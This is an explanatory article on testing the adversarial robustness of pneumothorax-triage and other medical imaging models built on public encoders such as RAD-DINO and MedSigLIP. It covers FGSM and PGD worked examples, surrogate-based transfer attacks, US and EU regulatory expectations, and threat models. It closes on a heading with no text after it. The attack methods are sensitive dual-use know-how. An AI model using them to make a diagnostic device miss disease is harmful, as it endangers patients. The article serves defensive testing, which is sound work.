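# Testing the Adversarial Robustness of Medical Imaging Models Fine-Tuned from Public Base Models

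## Adapted imaging models and adversarial perturbations

Many developers of medical imaging software start from a neural network that another organisation has trained and published. This *base model* has learned from a broad collection of images, sometimes hundreds of thousands of X-rays and sometimes ordinary photographs. The developer downloads its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and adapts it to one clinical task with a smaller set of labelled images. The result is the *adapted model*, which runs inside the medical device. Adversarial robustness is how well such a model keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input by amounts so small that a radiologist would probably not notice.

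The developer mainly wants the base model's *encoder*, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. To this the developer adds an output layer, a small final stage that turns the features into an answer such as the probability of a disease.

The example from here on is an invented triage tool for pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. The tool scores each incoming chest X-ray from 0 to 1 and moves those scoring 0.5 or more to the top of the radiologist's reading list. Its developer built it by fine-tuning a public encoder on X-rays from partner hospitals and keeps the resulting weights secret.

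### Three ways to adapt an encoder

The lightest method is the *linear probe*. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis* (2025) describes it as freezing the encoder and training only a linear classifier on the features. The encoder in the device is therefore an exact copy of a public file. If the encoder produces 768 features, a yes-or-no task needs 769 trained numbers, one weight per feature and a constant.

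*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, also freezes the original weights but adds small trainable matrices beside them. If $W$ is one of the encoder's weight matrices, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $x$ is the input to that layer, then the layer's output $h$ becomes, in the notation of *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025),

$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, the developer trains 12,288 numbers and keeps the original 589,824 fixed. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted encoder is initially identical to the base model. After training, the developer can add $\gamma BA$ to $W$ and release a single matrix, which requires no more computation than the original.

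*Full fine-tuning* allows all the weights to change, but they may change only slightly. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, adapted eight public encoders to chest X-ray tasks. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.0000001 for the encoder and 0.0001 for the output layer. They chose the smaller rate so that the encoder would not lose what it had learned. A device documented as "fully fine-tuned" may therefore contain an encoder whose weights are still close to those of the public one.

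### Public encoders and their terms

Google's *MedSigLIP* (July 2025) is a 400-million-parameter encoder for images of 448 by 448 pixels. Google trained it on X-rays, pathology slides, skin and eye images, CT and MRI slices, and non-medical pictures. Google describes the model as a development tool and "not a finished product", and requires independent validation of any medical application built on it. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) allow developers to distribute adapted versions if they seek authorisation from the health regulator where required. The terms forbid any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google terminates the agreement, the developer must delete the adapted models too.

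RAD-DINO is a narrower model. Microsoft trained it on 882,775 chest X-rays from five public datasets, starting from DINOv2, a general image encoder whose weights are also public. A device built on RAD-DINO therefore derives from two public models. Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO* gives the licence as MIT, which permits commercial use, but states that the model is "not meant to be used for clinical practice". The licence has changed. Microsoft (2025) listed the same encoder in its Azure catalogue under MSRLA, a Microsoft research licence, while the file history of Microsoft's *rad-dino* repository records a switch to MIT. A manufacturer would benefit from keeping a copy of the terms that came with the version it downloaded.

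MahmoodLab's pathology model *UNI2-h* is available only for non-commercial academic research. Commercial use of the model or its derivatives requires prior approval, and users must share their contact details before downloading the files.

These terms matter to a manufacturer, which must be able to show a right to the model it sells, but they do little to stop an attacker, who needs only a copy of the weights.

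### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

*Sensitivity* is the share of images with the disease that a device flags. *Specificity* is the share of images without the disease that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the developer of the triage product tests it on 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a pneumothorax. The product flags 180 of these and 80 of the other 800, so its sensitivity is 180/200, or 0.90, and its specificity is 720/800, also 0.90. Both figures depend on the threshold. If the developer lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3, the product would catch at least as many cases and raise at least as many false alarms.

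The *AUC* (also written AUROC) is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It therefore does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting half. For example, if two X-rays with a pneumothorax score 0.9 and 0.7, and two without score 0.4 and 0.2, all four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1. If the scores of the two diseased images drop to 0.3 and 0.1, only one pair is in the right order (0.3 against 0.2) and the AUC is 0.25.

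An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the scores still carry information about the disease, but healthy patients tend to rank above sick ones, so reversing the ranking would do better than chance. For a triage product, this is worse than a random order because it pushes urgent cases towards the back of the queue.

A model can also fail while its AUC stays high. If all four of the original scores were halved, to 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1, their order would not change and the AUC would still be 1, but no image would reach the 0.5 threshold, so sensitivity would be zero. A tester therefore needs sensitivity and specificity at the device's actual threshold as well as the AUC.

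Published AUCs suggest which adaptation method a developer is likely to choose. With linear probes, the six medical encoders that Li and colleagues tested reached AUCs of 0.877 to 0.964 for pneumothorax. Full fine-tuning raised RAD-DINO from 0.915 to 0.924 but gave the strongest encoders no statistically significant gain, so a developer who starts from a good chest X-ray encoder has little reason to alter it much. A developer who starts from a general encoder has more reason to do so. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, both trained without medical images, on seven collections totalling 816,183 radiographs. A frozen DINOv3 encoder with 7 billion parameters did worse than fully fine-tuned networks with 86 to 89 million. Testers can therefore expect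 to meet both devices with largely unaltered encoders and devices with fully fine-tuned ones.

Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest tube. In the dataset that Li and colleagues used, about 74% of the images with a pneumothorax showed a tube, against 11% of those without. A program that detected only tubes would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.81 on those images, and Li and colleagues found that the encoders did use tubes as a shortcut. Triage concerns patients who have not yet been treated, so a high AUC on such data is weaker evidence of usefulness for triage than it seems.

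### Adversarial perturbations and the budget ε

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define it for a model $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a perturbation $\delta$:

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \quad f(\hat{x}) \neq y, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

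The last condition uses the maximum norm, the one on which Dong and colleagues concentrate. It allows every pixel to change at once, each by up to ε, the *perturbation budget*. How large a budget a test should allow depends on the attacker it is meant to simulate.

The perturbation size ε can only be interpreted alongside the intensity scale. Four grey levels out of 255 are 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.031 on the scale from −1 to 1 that MedSigLIP takes as input, because that scale is twice as wide. Two laboratories that both report "ε = 0.03" may therefore have run attacks of different strength. Original radiograph files also often hold far more than 256 levels of brightness. For RAD-DINO, Microsoft stretched each training image so that its darkest pixel became 0 and its brightest 255. One grey level after stretching covers about 16 original values if the image spans 4,000 values,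 but only about four if it spans 1,000.

### Computing a perturbation with FGSM and PGD

Training adjusts the weights to make a *loss* small, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

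$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss and $\theta$ represents the model's weights. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the direction and changes every pixel by the full budget.

A classifier with three pixels is small enough to do by hand. Let the image be $x = (0.60, 0.40, 0.50)$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights $w = (2, -3, 1)$ and the constant $b = -0.2$. The raw score is

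$$z = 2(0.60) - 3(0.40) + 1(0.50) - 0.2 = 0.3$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns this into a probability of 0.574, so the classifier correctly reports disease. For a diseased image the usual loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is $-(1-\sigma(z))\,w$, which comes to $(-0.85, 1.28, -0.43)$. The signs are minus, plus, minus. With ε = 0.1 the attacker darkens the first pixel, brightens the second and darkens the third, which gives $(0.50, 0.50, 0.40)$. The new score is

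$$z = 2(0.50) - 3(0.50) + 1(0.40) - 0.2 = -0.3$$

The probability falls to 0.426, and the classifier misses the disease. The score drops by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 6). No change within the budget could lower it more.

For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the worst case exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, and one large step can miss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard strong attack, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

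$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In the three-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.04$, the first pixel goes from 0.60 to 0.56, 0.52, and then 0.48, and the projection raises it to 0.50.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from small images of digits and everyday objects, and it does not rule out a rare perturbation that PGD misses and that produces a much higher loss.

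### Why random noise is a different test

*Natural corruption* is unintended image degradation, such as sensor noise, blur, patient movement or a scanner artefact. It can be far more visible than an adversarial perturbation yet do far less harm to the model's output, as a linear classifier illustrates. Suppose the classifier takes $n$ pixels as input and its weights all have the same magnitude $m$. FGSM changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ so that all the changes move the score in the same direction, shifting it by $\varepsilon m n$. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$ at each pixel mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the score by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The FGSM shift is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 448 for a grey image of 448 by 448 pixels. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a guide to the size of the gap.

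Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training with random noise protects a network against FGSM. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. After training with random noise of the same size as the FGSM perturbation, such a network misclassified 86.2% with one type of training noise and 90.4% with another.

Noise heavy enough to hide the signs of disease moves the AUC towards 0.5, but an attacker can push it towards 0 by lowering the scores of sick patients and raising those of healthy ones.

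### White-box, query and transfer attacks

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient, and attacks differ in where the attacker gets one. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the weights of the device's model and computes the gradient directly. In a *query attack*, the attacker lacks the weights but can submit images and use the outputs to search for a harmful change. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the *surrogate*, and relies on it also working on the target. The attacker needs no contact with the device until the perturbation is ready.

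The literature often calls both query and transfer attacks "black-box", but definitions of the term vary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reserves it for attackers who can only observe the target's outputs. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) extends it to attackers who never query the target, and describes the surrogate-based attack as the most realistic one for medical systems. If a test report uses only the term "black-box", readers cannot tell which of the two attacks was run.

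Keeping the weights secret prevents a white-box attack on the triage product, and limiting access can slow a query attack. But the developer started from a public encoder, which an attacker can also download. The attacker can train an output layer for it on a public pneumothorax dataset, run PGD on this surrogate with full access to its gradients, and submit the altered X-ray to the product once. The perturbation may also work on the product because the surrogate and the secret model started from the same encoder and still compute similar features.

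## What regulators ask about robustness and third-party models

Before selling the triage product, the developer must convince a regulator or an independent inspection body that the product is safe and effective. The market and the legal status of each regulatory text determine whether the evidence must cover adversarial perturbations or the public encoder inside the product. Statutes and regulations are binding. Reviewers also work from guidance documents and technical standards, which are usually not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow them must justify its approach.

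### Binding law in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that developers can struggle to tell whether their software legally counts as a device. The triage product clearly counts as one, because Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians but not software that analyses medical images.

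FDA regulates this type of product as "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". The manufacturer normally files a 510(k) submission to argue that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limitations, fix a test protocol in advance, show that the triage is effective, and analyse the hazards. The regulation does not cover deliberate attacks or the model's origin.

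In December 2022, Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to cover "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A product that receives X-rays over a hospital network will almost certainly qualify. FDA broadly interprets what counts as being able to connect. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, describes companies surprised by the depth of FDA's questions about products whose only connection is a USB port.

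Under Section 524B, the manufacturer of a cyber device must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale. It must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, issue patches, and supply a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the software in the product. The section does not mention machine learning. Its wording is broad enough to cover an attack that uses a doctored X-ray, but Congress left FDA to decide what evidence would be sufficient.

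The bill of materials must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. Congress did not specify whether a file of downloaded weights is such a component. In its premarket cybersecurity guidance, revised in 2025, FDA recommends listing each component's supplier, name, version, support period and known vulnerabilities. These fields suit a code library better than an encoder. Model publishers rarely announce an end-of-support date, and vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in code, so a search may find nothing even when researchers have published an attack on the encoder. The manufacturer should still list the encoder, with its exact version and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. This takes very little effort and lets a tester confirm which public model to attack.

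FDA's quality management regulation is also binding. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality systems in device companies. The manufacturer must validate its design, manage risk and control what it obtains from suppliers. Supplier control is difficult when the base model is a free download, because the licence rarely gives the manufacturer any right to audit the publisher or demand its training records. The manufacturer is still responsible, as Google states explicitly in its terms for MedSigLIP.

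### The FDA draft guidance of January 2025

FDA's most detailed account of what it wants to see for AI is the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it issued on 7 January 2025 and has not yet finalised. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the B-list, the lower of FDA's two priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October 2026 that finalising it was now among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months.

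Finalising the draft would not make its recommendations compulsory. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a suggestion, and a manufacturer may use another approach if it satisfies the underlying law. But FDA states that it wrote the draft's cybersecurity recommendations to help makers of cyber devices meet their obligations under section 524B. A manufacturer that does not follow them would need another way to show reasonable assurance.

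FDA recommends describing the model's architecture, inputs, outputs, parameters, loss function and image preprocessing in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. Developers who used a pre-trained model should also explain in the submission how they obtained it and what dataset it was trained on.

The second request can be hard to meet. The manufacturer of a product built on RAD-DINO could name the five public X-ray datasets that Microsoft used. But Microsoft started from Meta's DINOv2, and Meta has not released the 142 million images it used to train that model, so the manufacturer can identify that dataset but cannot inspect it. FDA does not explain in the draft how far back the disclosure should go.

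FDA wants validation results on independent data, generally from hospitals that did not contribute to development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Performance estimates should include confidence intervals. Where the risk justifies it, the manufacturer should assess robustness, a word the draft also uses here for how the model handles "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use".

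FDA's examples suggest that that phrase refers to natural corruptions, although a reader could take it to include attacks. In an appendix on repeatability, FDA observes that an image classifier may be sensitive to shifts, rotations, changes in lighting and random noise. A robustness report that covers only these corruptions does not answer the question about attackers.

FDA covers deliberate attacks in the cybersecurity section, which lists seven AI risks. In *model evasion*, the risk that matches the perturbations described earlier, an attacker crafts or modifies an input so that the model misclassifies it. *Data poisoning* means inserting false or altered data, such as mislabelled X-rays in the training set. *Model inversion/stealing* covers attempts to infer details of a model or to replicate it. A good copy of the triage model would also help with evasion, because an attacker could use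 it as a surrogate.

The other four are data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Some of these are odd to list as threats. Overfitting, for example, is when a model learns the peculiarities of its training set. It normally happens by accident, but FDA's list assumes someone could cause it on purpose. The entry on bias is more useful here because it includes attackers who embed backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates) or exploit pre-trained models with inherent biases.

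The submission should explain how the cybersecurity testing addresses the model's risks. At a minimum, FDA names malformed input testing, also called fuzz testing, and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds software broken or unexpected files to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. An X-ray altered by projected gradient descent is a valid file with the right dimensions and ordinary pixel values, so a fuzz test would not flag it. Penetration testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. They may also attack the model, but only if the manufacturer includes it in their assignment and they have the skills.

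A manufacturer could therefore run both named tests and learn nothing about adversarial perturbations. It would struggle to explain how its testing addresses model evasion, a risk FDA lists by name. The most sensible reading of the draft is that a manufacturer should test for evasion wherever its threat analysis finds evasion plausible, even though FDA does not name a test for it.

FDA suggests two controls against evasion: adversarial training (training the model on perturbed images) and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. It warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they managed the trade-off. Input checks have the same difficulty as fuzz tests, because a perturbed X-ray matches most patterns that a simple check would look for.

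Some manufacturers may instead add a filter that rejects suspicious images. FDA's advice on quality-control algorithms would then be relevant. FDA warns that such an algorithm can make a device look better by discarding difficult cases, and recommends a further analysis that counts every rejected image as a model failure. For example, if a filter rejects 50 of 1,000 test images and the model classifies 931 of the other 950 correctly, accuracy is 98% on the accepted images but 93.1% under this analysis. The manufacturer should also report the proportion of images rejected.

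### Does the draft deal with downloaded models?

In January 2025, the law firm DLA Piper wrote in *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* that the FDA's draft "does not directly address" the use and integration of third-party or open-source foundation models. Foundation models include large base models such as MedSigLIP.

The claim is correct in the narrow sense that FDA's draft has no separate recommendations for models that come from another company or a public repository. But FDA does ask for an explanation of any pre-trained model, including its training data and how the developer obtained the model. A developer who downloaded an encoder would have to name a third party as the source. DLA Piper acknowledges this request later in the same article. The draft also refers manufacturers to FDA's existing guidance on off-the-shelf software, which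 covers components whose development the manufacturer did not control.

A manufacturer would therefore be wrong to conclude from DLA Piper's sentence that it may leave a public encoder out of the submission. The firm is more convincing when it complains that FDA does not explain how much information about the model would be enough, or what to do if information is unavailable, as with the missing DINOv2 images.

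As a partial solution, DLA Piper proposed letting the publisher of a foundation model file technical information with FDA in confidence, so that device manufacturers could refer to the file without seeing it. FDA has since taken up a similar idea in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published in August 2026 and open for comment until 19 October 2026. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the discussion paper, including some on "foundation model device master files". The arrangement would help only if publishers took part, and a publisher that wants to avoid a manufacturer's obligations may see little reason to.

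The FDA paper would not settle what regulators expect of the triage product. FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and is not intended to set regulatory expectations. It also covers only devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A classifier that turns an X-ray into a score between 0 and 1 is not generative in the ordinary sense, though its manufacturer may still know very little about the underlying encoder.

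### Downloaded weights under existing software rules

FDA's older guidance on off-the-shelf software already covers components that a manufacturer did not write. It defines off-the-shelf software as a generally available component over which the manufacturer cannot claim complete life cycle control, and a public encoder fits this definition well. FDA recommends that the manufacturer identify the component and its version, explain why it is suitable, state its limitations, test it, and control changes to it. If a failure could cause serious harm, FDA also looks for evidence that the supplier developed the component properly. The manufacturer remains responsible for the safety and performance of the whole device.

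IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software development, has a related category called *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP. It covers generally available software that was not developed for the medical device in question, and earlier software without adequate development records. RAD-DINO falls into this category because Microsoft published it for research. MedSigLIP does too, because Google intended it for healthcare developers but not for this particular product, and outsiders do not have its full development records.

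Treating model weights as software, even though they are numbers, is the more natural and more cautious reading of IEC 62304. The standard predates public foundation models and does not mention weights, but its definition of a software item includes "control data" as well as code, and the weights determine what the program computes.

The duties under IEC 62304 depend on the software's safety class, which reflects how much harm a failure could cause. In every class, the manufacturer records the component's title, publisher and version. In the two higher classes, it also specifies what the component must do and how well, states what hardware and software it needs, and reviews any published list of known faults. For the pneumothorax product, the manufacturer might specify the input size, the intensity scale and the minimum AUC that a linear probe on the encoder must reach. It could also add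 a robustness requirement, although the standard does not require it to.

The device's documentation should name the base model whichever adaptation method the developer used. If the developer used a linear probe, or used LoRA and kept the added matrices separate, the manufacturer can document the encoder as a separate component. After a LoRA merge or full fine-tuning, no public file matches the encoder in the device, and a manufacturer might describe the encoder as its own software and omit the source. That would be a mistake for security purposes, because the weights may still be close to the public ones.

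FDA recognises IEC 62304 as a consensus standard, and European inspection bodies commonly treat it as the state of the art. Neither American nor European law requires it by name, but few manufacturers will want to argue for an alternative.

### What AAMI CR515 adds

IEC 62304 is about careful development, and most of it would apply even if nobody attacked medical devices. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, covered attacks in a 2025 report, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning-enabled medical devices*, known as CR515. FDA has recognised the report, which means that manufacturers can cite it in a submission but don't have to follow it.

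According to Hogan Lovells, CR515 lists 15 types of threat across the life of a model. One is adversarial evasion, in which crafted inputs cause misclassification while the device is running. Another is attacks on the AI supply chain through compromised machine learning libraries or other third-party components. The supply chain entry usefully adds to FDA's list of seven, which mentions pre-trained models only as an example under bias.

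The report supplements AAMI SW96, a standard for managing security risk, with advice on threat modelling and on linking each threat to patient safety. Manufacturers usually rate a safety risk by the severity of the harm and the probability of the fault. They can estimate how often a disk fails from past failures, but they have no such record for attacks on a new model, so they need a separate method for security risk. FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance therefore recommends rating *exploitability*, or how easily an attacker could carry out the attack.

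For the triage product, the harm would be a delay in treating a collapsed lung. Having to steal the model would be a substantial obstacle for an attacker, but one who can download the encoder can prepare the perturbation without doing so, which suggests a higher exploitability rating. How much higher depends on whether perturbations computed on the public model also work on the fine-tuned model, and a manufacturer cannot determine that from a standard.

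FDA's questions give these recommendations some practical force. Hogan Lovells has noticed a "dramatic increase" in FDA's AI-specific cybersecurity questions. The firm's examples concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, and none shows FDA asking for test results against adversarial perturbations. FDA may still ask for such results without this being publicly known, because correspondence about submissions is normally confidential.

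### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 is the main European law in force for medical devices. It requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and manufacturers must develop it according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. They must also set out the IT security measures needed to run the software as intended. As in the United States, these duties are general, and the MDR does not mention adversarial inputs or pre-trained models.

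The AI Act of 2024 does mention them. It imposes its heaviest duties on *high-risk* AI systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment under the MDR. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs this assessment, which is done by a private inspection body called a notified body. The triage product would therefore be high-risk, and its manufacturer would be the *provider*, the party responsible for compliance.

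Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It treats errors and faults separately from attacks. For attacks, the provider must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for manipulation, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"). No binding US law or regulation on medical devices is as specific.

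Other provisions cover documentation. The technical documentation must describe any third-party pre-trained systems the manufacturer used and how it integrated or modified them. It must also describe the test procedures and the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and include signed and dated test reports. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the manufacturer tested the system. Hospitals could use this information to compare products if manufacturers measured robustness in the same way.

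The AI Act also tries to give manufacturers some leverage over their suppliers. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The article exempts components released to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The encoders RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP are unlikely to count as general-purpose, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines reserve that term mainly for large models that generate text, speech, images or video. RAD-DINO therefore appears to be exempt under its current MIT licence. MedSigLIP may not be, because Google's terms restrict how developers can use it.

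None of these AI Act duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including the MDR. Products already on the market by then will be subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly.

The Omnibus also sets an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for a separate list of high-risk uses that includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A product that sorts a radiologist's reading list probably falls outside that entry because it ranks images rather than patients. A manufacturer that markets such a product for triage in emergency departments would need legal advice before relying on this distinction.

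A pending revision of the MDR could matter more than the delay. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Article 15 would then no longer apply to them directly, but the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it wrote more detailed rules under the MDR. Manufacturers might therefore face similar requirements later under device law, but August 2028 would no longer be a firm deadline. A manufacturer planning a product for 2028 still has good reason to prepare the Article 15 evidence, since the proposal may change or fail.

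The United Kingdom has no comparable rule. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 set general safety and performance requirements and do not mention adversarial examples. RAPS reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* that UK and US regulators have discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, but these discussions do not require anyone to test an X-ray classifier.

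### Required, recommended and unspecified

| | Binding now | Binding from August 2028, unless the MDR revision changes it | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to adversarial perturbations | General security duties only: section 524B in the US, the MDR in the EU | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate (Article 15) | Address model evasion (FDA draft, AAMI CR515) |
| Disclosure of the base model | Software bill of materials for US cyber devices, though its application to weights is unclear | Description of third-party pre-trained systems and how the provider modified them | Training data and source (FDA draft); identity and version (IEC 62304, FDA off-the-shelf guidance) |
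| Responsibility for the finished device | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, as provider | Manufacturer |

None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for adversarial robustness or specifies a perturbation budget ε, an attack algorithm, a number of test images or a maximum loss of sensitivity. They also do not require the manufacturer to test the adapted model against perturbations computed on the public base model. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and directs the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

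Two manufacturers could therefore both report that they had tested robustness after running very different tests. One might add random noise to 100 X-rays, while the other runs projected gradient descent on 2,000 with full access to the weights. A reader of either report needs to know the attack, the perturbation budget and its intensity scale, the model used to compute the perturbation, and the sensitivity and specificity before and after the attack.

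Some discretion over the pass mark is reasonable, since a missed pneumothorax and a slightly misplaced organ outline do not call for the same limit. But it also allows a manufacturer to choose the pass mark after seeing the results. FDA already asks for pre-specified acceptance criteria in clinical performance studies, and the same practice would work for robustness tests too. A US manufacturer can also submit its proposed attack, budget and pass mark to FDA for comment before testing. It would do this through the Q-Submission programme, which FDA recommends for novel validation methods. Manufacturers that plan to update the model after launch can use the same meeting to discuss a predetermined change control plan, on which FDA issued final guidance in August 2025.

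## Deciding which attackers to test against

The triage product may withstand an attacker who has only the public encoder and a single attempt, yet fail against an engineer who has copied its weights. A test result therefore means little until the tester states which attacker the test simulates. Security specialists call that statement a *threat model*. Bortsova and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Writing it down before the test makes the robustness claim falsifiable, because another laboratory can attack under the same assumptions. When Bortsova and colleagues reviewed earlier work on medical imaging, they knew of no published robustness study with an explicit threat model.

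### Goal and access

An attacker might want the triage product to score a sick patient below 0.5, which leaves an urgent X-ray in the ordinary queue, or to score a healthy patient at 0.5 or more, which moves that patient forward and delays other patients. The tester should measure these two attacks separately because they would benefit different people and cause different harm.

For products that choose among many findings, testers also need to choose between *untargeted* attacks, which succeed if the product gives any wrong answer, and *targeted* attacks, which succeed only if it gives one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are never easier than untargeted ones, so a low targeted success rate does not show that the product resists untargeted attacks.

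Access means at what point the attacker can alter the images, how many times, and by how much. Bortsova and colleagues assumed an attacker who alters only the input, does so only after the model is in use, and never queries the target. They also assumed that the altered image goes straight into the network, which favours the attacker because a real product resizes and rescales the image first.

### Four levels of knowledge

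Using a public base model mainly changes what the attacker knows about the target. The table lists four levels of knowledge that cover most attackers, and each level includes those above it.

| Level | What the attacker has | Attack on the triage product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public base model only | Compute a change that disturbs the public encoder's features |
| 2 | The base model and public medical data | Fine-tune a surrogate for pneumothorax and compute the change on it |
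| 3 | Also the ability to query the device | Submit images and use the answers to improve the change or the surrogate |
| 4 | The device's full weights | Run a white-box attack on the device's own model |

Real attackers do not always gain capabilities in this order. For example, a hospital technician may be able to submit images without knowing which encoder the product contains. The technician might find out, so treating the levels as cumulative avoids underestimating such an attacker.

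At level 1 the attacker has no output layer for pneumothorax, so cannot compute a loss for that diagnosis, but can compute the encoder's features and look for a change to the image that moves them far from their original values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with UNI2-h, MahmoodLab's pathology encoder, in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. They computed a *universal perturbation*, which is one noise pattern that can be added to any image. The method needs example images but no diagnoses.

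A level 2 attacker also has labelled medical images, which are available in many public X-ray collections. The attacker then only needs to know which base model to start from. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to publish the architecture, the initial weights or the names of public training sets, but to still publish how they evaluated the product.

However, a tester should assume that the attacker knows the base model, because it is hard to keep secret. The MIT licence requires anyone who distributes RAD-DINO to include its copyright notice, a bill of materials may name the encoder, and the company's researchers may have described it in a paper. There are also few good public chest X-ray encoders, so an attacker could try them all.

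For level 3, the threat model should specify how many queries the attacker can make and whether the device returns a score or only a flag. A score gives the attacker more information because it shows whether a small change helped even when the flag stays the same.

An outsider is least likely to reach level 4, but it is the easiest level for the manufacturer to test because the manufacturer already has the weights. Bortsova and colleagues summarise advice from Carlini and colleagues to test against the best-informed attacker, and add that a company testing its own product may care more about the most likely attackers. It makes sense to test against both. If the product withstands a well-run level 4 attack, attackers who know less are unlikely to do better. If it fails, as undefended networks usually do, the results at levels 1 and 2 show how much protection keeping the weights secret provides.

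### How a known base helps an attacker copy the device

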